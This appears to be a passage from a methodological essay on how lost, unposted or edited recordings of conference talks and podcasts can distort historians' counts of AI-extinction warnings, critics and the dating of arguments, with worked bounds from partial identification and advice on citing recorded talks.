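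Trouillot warned that the four moments overlap and that different silences need different remedies. When he wrote about a forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution, he only had to rearrange evidence already in the sources. But people at the time had found the revolution itself unthinkable and treated it as insignificant in their records, so finding more of those records would not have helped. Historians of AI safety face both problems. The questions after Yudkowsky's TED talk were missing from a forum transcript but survived in a comment below it. However, if an organiser never invited a critic, historians cannot recover the talk that critic would have given by searching the videos.

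Trouillot also thought of silencing as something people do, remarking that "mentions and silences are thus active" (quoted in Overland's *Silencing the past*, 2020). That describes TED's decision about Hanauer better than YouTube's security change, but both kinds of silence can distort a count.

### What twelve missing talks can hide

In an invented example, a conference has 40 talks on its programme and the organisers post 28 of them. Half of the posted talks, 14, warn that AI could cause human extinction, but nobody knows whether the 12 unposted talks did. The true share of talks giving the warning could be anywhere from 35 per cent (14 of 40), if none of the unposted talks did, to 65 per cent (26 of 40), if all of them did.

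This calculation is a simple case of a method that economists call partial identification. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), a post on an econometrics blog, credits the economist Charles Manski with working out such worst-case limits in 1990, by giving the unseen cases first the lowest possible value and then the highest. With coverage as the share of the programme that people can watch, the limits are

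lowest share = coverage × share among the videos

highest share = lowest share + (1 − coverage)

Here the lowest possible share is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the highest is 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. The gap between them always equals the missing share of the programme, so for a conference with 95 per cent coverage it is only five percentage points.

Any narrower answer needs an assumption. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, wrote that "data alone do not suffice" and that researchers must always assume something about how they got their sample. A historian who reports 50 per cent assumes that the missing talks resembled the posted ones. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the method, describes the alternative of finding every answer consistent with the data and the assumptions the researcher is willing to make.

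The programme may justify some assumptions about the missing talks. If seven of the 12 had titles about computer chips or ageing, and the historian assumes that none of those seven warned of extinction, at most five of the missing talks did. The highest possible share of all talks that gave the warning then falls to 19 out of 40, or 47.5 per cent, so the 50 per cent found among the videos must be too high for the programme as a whole. Titles can mislead, as Yudkowsky's did in 2010.

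The 2010 Singularity Summit lets us check estimates made from incomplete recordings, because the missing videos turned up later. Five of the first 12 videos, or 42 per cent, were about AI. Depending on the topics of the other 10 sessions, AI could have accounted for anywhere from 5 to 15 of the 22 sessions, or 23 to 68 per cent. The later lists put the share at 32 per cent, which is within that wide range but ten points below the share among the first videos.

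### If organisers prefer warnings

The invented conference can also show how much a preference for warnings matters. Let r be the share of warnings that the organisers posted divided by the share of other talks that they posted. Then

warnings per other talk on the programme = warnings per other talk among the videos ÷ r

| How readily organisers posted warnings (r) | Warnings among the 40 talks | True share |
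|---|---|---|
| 0.54 times as readily as other talks | 26 | 65% |
| 0.67 times | 24 | 60% |
| Equally readily | 20 | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 16 | 40% |
| 1.86 times | 14 | 35% |

If the organisers had been twice as likely to post a warning as any other talk, the formula would give one warning for every two other talks, a true share of 33 per cent. That is slightly below the minimum possible share, because 14 warnings are already on video. Even if the organisers posted every warning, they can't have favoured warnings by more than 1.86 to one at this conference. Assuming a two-to-one preference therefore puts the estimate at the bottom of the range.

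For AI sessions in the first batch of videos from the 2010 Summit, r was about 1.5. A preference of that size can arise without anyone trying to mislead.

A change in r from one year to the next can look like a change in what speakers believed. Suppose 20 of the 40 speakers at the invented conference give warnings every year. In the first year the organisers post 14 of the warnings and 14 of the other talks. Then they notice that frightening videos attract more viewers, and the next year they post 18 warnings and 9 other talks. Warnings rise from 50 to 67 per cent of the videos, although they are still half of the talks given.

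A historian who calculated the worst-case limits would avoid this mistake. They run from 35 to 65 per cent in the first year and from 45 to 78 per cent in the second, so the true share could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. With 90 per cent coverage in both years, the same two figures would give ranges of 45 to 55 and 60 to 70 per cent. Those ranges don't overlap, so the historian could safely say that warnings had become more common on the programme.

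### "Speakers grew more alarmed"

Several filters would exaggerate a rise in alarm. Organisers may start posting more of the talks that frighten people, and searches miss fewer keywords in newer recordings with clearer sound. Hiding old videos makes the number of warnings appear to rise more steeply, but it changes the share of each year's talks that contain warnings only if the hidden talks differ from the rest. Other filters would understate the rise. TED's wish for new angles could keep repeated warnings off its website, and TEDx fact-checkers who ask for "may" in place of "will" could make later speakers sound calmer than they were.

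The dates and number of videos are especially poor evidence of alarm. Towards AI, a technology site, treated the volume and pace of TED's AI videos as part of the field's story. They show what TED chose to release and when, but TED could have been responding to its viewers' interest in ChatGPT, and it can release a talk such as Yudkowsky's twelve weeks after it was given.

The best check is to follow the same people over time, so that a change of speakers isn't mistaken for a change of mind. *From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of posts on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, comes close to this. It found that attention shifted towards more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, but that most authors on the forum wrote about the whole range of risks, so the forum had not simply split into camps. The word "alarmed" needs care here, because people who turn from extinction to nearer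 dangers may be more worried, less worried or just worried about something else.

Newspapers provide another check. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two people each classified 400 news sentences that mentioned danger, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. One found that the share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35 to 64 per cent, and the other found a rise from 31 to 67.5 per cent. Conference organisers don't decide what newspapers print, so this is good independent evidence that public discussion became more alarmed. But editors choose which experts to quote, so it doesn't show that any given expert changed their mind.

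### A test on 491 podcast episodes

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analyses what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about the risks of AI. The podcast's host chooses guests much as a conference organiser chooses speakers. The September 2026 version of the paper covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised each guest's views, extracted 1,943 conclusions with the reasoning behind them, and labelled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral on each topic it covered.

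The researchers obtained 491 of the 493 episodes of Fridman's podcast, and the two missing ones could hardly change the results. But the sample includes only people Fridman invited. On extinction and similar risks, guests reached 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. That ratio is weak evidence of opinion among AI researchers, partly because a guest who reached four conclusions counts four times.

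The paper also reports that the odds of a pessimistic conclusion, meaning the ratio of pessimistic conclusions to all others, were 1.47 times as high after ChatGPT came out as before. An increase of that size would raise the share of pessimistic conclusions from 40 per cent to just under 50. The statistical uncertainty is large, and the published figures are compatible with anything from a 7 per cent increase in the odds to a doubling.

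Uneven selection multiplies the odds in the same way, so the r of the invented conference applies here too. If Fridman's odds of inviting a pessimist rather than anyone else rose by a factor of 1.47, the whole trend would appear even if no guest changed their mind. The organisers of the 2010 Summit favoured AI talks by a slightly larger factor in their first batch of videos.

Later episodes were still slightly more pessimistic in a separate calculation that allowed for guests' professions and gender, which makes this explanation a little less likely. Inviting more writers and fewer engineers therefore doesn't fully explain the trend, though Fridman could still have chosen gloomier engineers. Comparing the earlier and later interviews of guests who came back would be a better test, but there may be too few of them to settle the matter.

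The questions could have changed as well. A guest will probably say more about extinction if Fridman asks about it than if he asks about chess. Koçak and colleagues left Fridman's side of the conversation out of the summaries, so their data can't show whether he began to ask about danger more often, though the full transcripts could.

Whisper supplied the text for episodes without an official transcript. If those were mostly early episodes, the quality of the text changed over the same years as the opinions. A language model can usually interpret a misspelt name correctly, but it may miss an error that still makes sense, such as "scrutable" for "inscrutable". Two doctoral students compared 200 extracted chains of reasoning with the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. Their check would not have caught a mistake that was already in a summary or a transcript.

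A historian can therefore cite the paper for a rise in pessimism on this podcast, but not for a rise among AI experts. The paper also doesn't establish that fear of extinction in particular grew, because the trend was clear only when the researchers pooled all topics. Their main finding has stronger support. They concluded that guests who disagreed about extinction differed mostly in their forecasts and causal beliefs, and seldom in their values. A separate project, which didn't depend on Fridman's choice of guests, brought opposing experts together for months and reached a similar conclusion.

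The filters do much less harm when the videos are the subject of study. *A Linguagem sobre Inteligência Artificial no TED Talks* (Righetto, 2025), a Brazilian dissertation, examined how experts describe AI in TED talks and found that they move between enthusiasm for technology and criticism of its social effects. The edited video is the right source for a study of what TED offers its viewers. Righetto also reproduced many of the speakers' slides, though TED's editors may have replaced some of them.

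### "The argument first appeared in 2007"

Missing recordings can only make an argument look younger than it is. The size of the error depends on how often people were making the argument as well as on how many talks survive. Suppose that someone makes it in one talk a year, and each talk has a 70 per cent chance of surviving as a recording. There is a 30 per cent chance that the first talk is lost and a 9 per cent chance that the first two are. The average delay before the first surviving recording is

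(1 − chance of survival) ÷ chance of survival = 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.4 years

If only 30 per cent of talks survive and speakers make an argument once a year, the earliest surviving recording dates from an average of 2.3 years after the argument was first made. If they make it only once every three years, the average delay is seven years. The dates are therefore least reliable for arguments that hardly anyone was making at first, which tend to be the ones whose origins historians want to find.

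Editing and incomplete transcripts also make an idea seem to appear later than it did. A wrong date can cause an error in either direction. Using the upload date makes a talk look too recent, but if an author revised a file after the date shown on it, a new passage can look too old.

Older texts are the best check on dates taken from recordings, and they often show that an idea is much older. Turing discussed the worry about machines that outthink people in a 1951 script. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* came out in 2001, five years before the first Singularity Summit, so the Summit recordings can't show when he began to write about the problem.

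Written sources also differ in where they start the history. A University of Nottingham blog traced the idea of AI as an existential risk through British newspapers, and dated the term's arrival on "the media map" to 2012, thanks to the new centre at Cambridge. That is a reasonable date for British newspapers. *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, a study of stories about a posthuman future that includes artificial superintelligence, draws mainly on American sources and begins in the 1960s. The two histories address different questions, but a reader looking for when people started to worry about superintelligent machines could find dates half a century apart. It is safer to write "the earliest recording in the Summit collection" than "the first time anyone argued this".

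### "Critics were rarely heard"

Most filters make critics look rarer than they were. Critics here are people who think that others exaggerate the danger of AI escaping human control. Organisers may prefer speakers who share their concerns, and a critic who isn't invited on stage may speak only from the audience, where there is often no microphone. Panels and question sessions also seem to get lost more easily than lectures, and editors cut remarks about the previous speaker.

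Worst-case limits are useful here because, when a view is rare among the videos, its true share of the talks could be much higher than its share of the videos but only slightly lower. If critics gave three of the 28 posted talks at the invented conference, they make up 11 per cent of the videos. Their share of the full programme could be anywhere from 7.5 to 37.5 per cent, depending on who gave the unposted talks, so the videos alone cannot show that critics were rarely heard.

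Some organisers deliberately choose speakers who disagree, which has the opposite effect. TED reportedly added Yudkowsky in 2023 because it wanted a more urgent voice, and an organiser with a programme full of warnings might likewise seek out a critic for contrast. An evenly balanced programme can make a small minority look like half the field, whichever side the minority is on.

A historian should look beyond the collections put together by people worried about AI before claiming that critics had no platform. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of the critics' arguments, cites a TED talk by Grady Booch, *Don't Fear Superintelligent AI*, and a TEDx talk by Oren Etzioni, *Artificial Intelligence will empower us, not exterminate us*. It dates both to November 2016 but doesn't make clear whether that is when the talks were given or when the videos were posted. Neither talk would turn up in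 a search of the Summit recordings or the effective altruism channels.

Surveys are better evidence than talks of how rare critics were, which is a separate question from whether they got a hearing. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers by a team at University College London, which suggests that most are not concerned. If so, the well-known speakers who warn of extinction are unusual in their profession. But the survey is recent, so it can't show what researchers thought when the Summits took place, and the people who answer a survey are also a selected group.

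### Can written sources fill the gaps?

Missing talks may do little harm, because the people who gave them also wrote papers, books, forum posts and emails. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the field formed and spread its ideas, lends this some support. It identifies four central activities: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Lectures are not among them. If people in the field argued mostly in writing, a historian could reconstruct most of their ideas without any videos.

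The objection is largely right about the content of arguments. Hanauer, Omohundro and Yudkowsky also wrote down much of what they argued on stage. A paper is often the better source for an argument, because it has room for the qualifications that a speaker drops to save time.

The best text for checking a talk is one by the same person from the same few months. If the two agree, the historian can quote the paper for the details and cite the talk as evidence that the speaker presented the argument to an audience. If a claim appears only in the talk, the speaker may have been simplifying, exaggerating or trying out an idea. If it appears only in the paper, the speaker may have left it out of the talk or thought of it later, or an editor may have cut it from the recording. Drafts, slides and notes from the hall can help to decide between these explanations. Even when the talk and paper agree,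 they are evidence of only one person's opinion and don't show how many others shared it.

The objection fails for tone, which Turing's typescripts don't preserve, and for audience questions, which seldom have a written version. Nobody could have learned from Yudkowsky's earlier article how he would answer the TED host's question about violence. The objection also fails for people who speak but don't publish, such as a government official or company manager who discusses AI safety on a panel but never writes about it publicly.

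Audience opinion is hard to recover even from a complete recording, because applause shows only that some people liked something. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people at a public event at Harvard University. Researchers asked them before and after the event how large they thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority society should give it. They also checked whether people who already knew the subject changed their views as much as newcomers. Neither a film of the hall nor the speakers' papers could have shown this. It is too late to survey audiences at the early Summits, so historians have to rely on blog posts, reports and people's memories.

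Forum posts and emails are filtered too. Authors can delete or rewrite old posts, and outsiders usually see private emails only when someone has a reason to release them, as happened in the dispute over Hanauer's talk. Historians should treat both as selected sources, which are most useful when they contain what is missing from the videos.

### Citing a recorded talk

A citation should let another person find the same words in the same version. For Yudkowsky's TED talk, it could read:

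> Eliezer Yudkowsky, "Will superintelligent AI end the world?", talk at TED2023, Vancouver, probably 18 April 2023. TED's edited video, released 11 July 2023, 10 min 32 s, with questions from 5:42. Watched 4 December 2026.

The date of the talk shows when the speaker made the argument, and the release date shows when the video became public. The viewing date helps if TED later replaces the file, and the running time helps to tell this version from others. A quotation also needs a timestamp, which applies only to the version cited, because every sentence comes later in a copy that keeps the host's introduction.

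Anyone quoting a talk should listen to the passage, from a sentence or two before the quotation to a sentence or two after it. This catches wrong words, missing conditions and remarks by someone other than the speaker. If the sound is unclear, they should mark the doubtful word. If the talk is one that TED has dubbed, they should listen to it in the original language.

A claim about many talks should state its coverage. If a historian writes that "14 of the 28 posted talks, from a programme of 40" warned of extinction, readers can work out the claim's limits, which they can't do from "half of the speakers warned of extinction". The historian should also say whether the count includes unlisted videos and other people's copies, and on what date the links worked. Koçak and colleagues set a good example by naming the two episodes they couldn't obtain, 84 and 100, and stating which kinds of transcript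 they used.

Where the law allows it, historians should save a copy of any recording that an argument depends on, including the video file, the page with its description and the transcript. A hash of the file, noted on the day of the download, will later show whether anyone has altered the copy. Koçak and colleagues published their code and results but not the transcripts, which their program downloads again from public sources. If the podcast corrects a transcript or removes an episode, anyone who repeats the study will work from different evidence, and only a saved copy of the original text would show what had changed.
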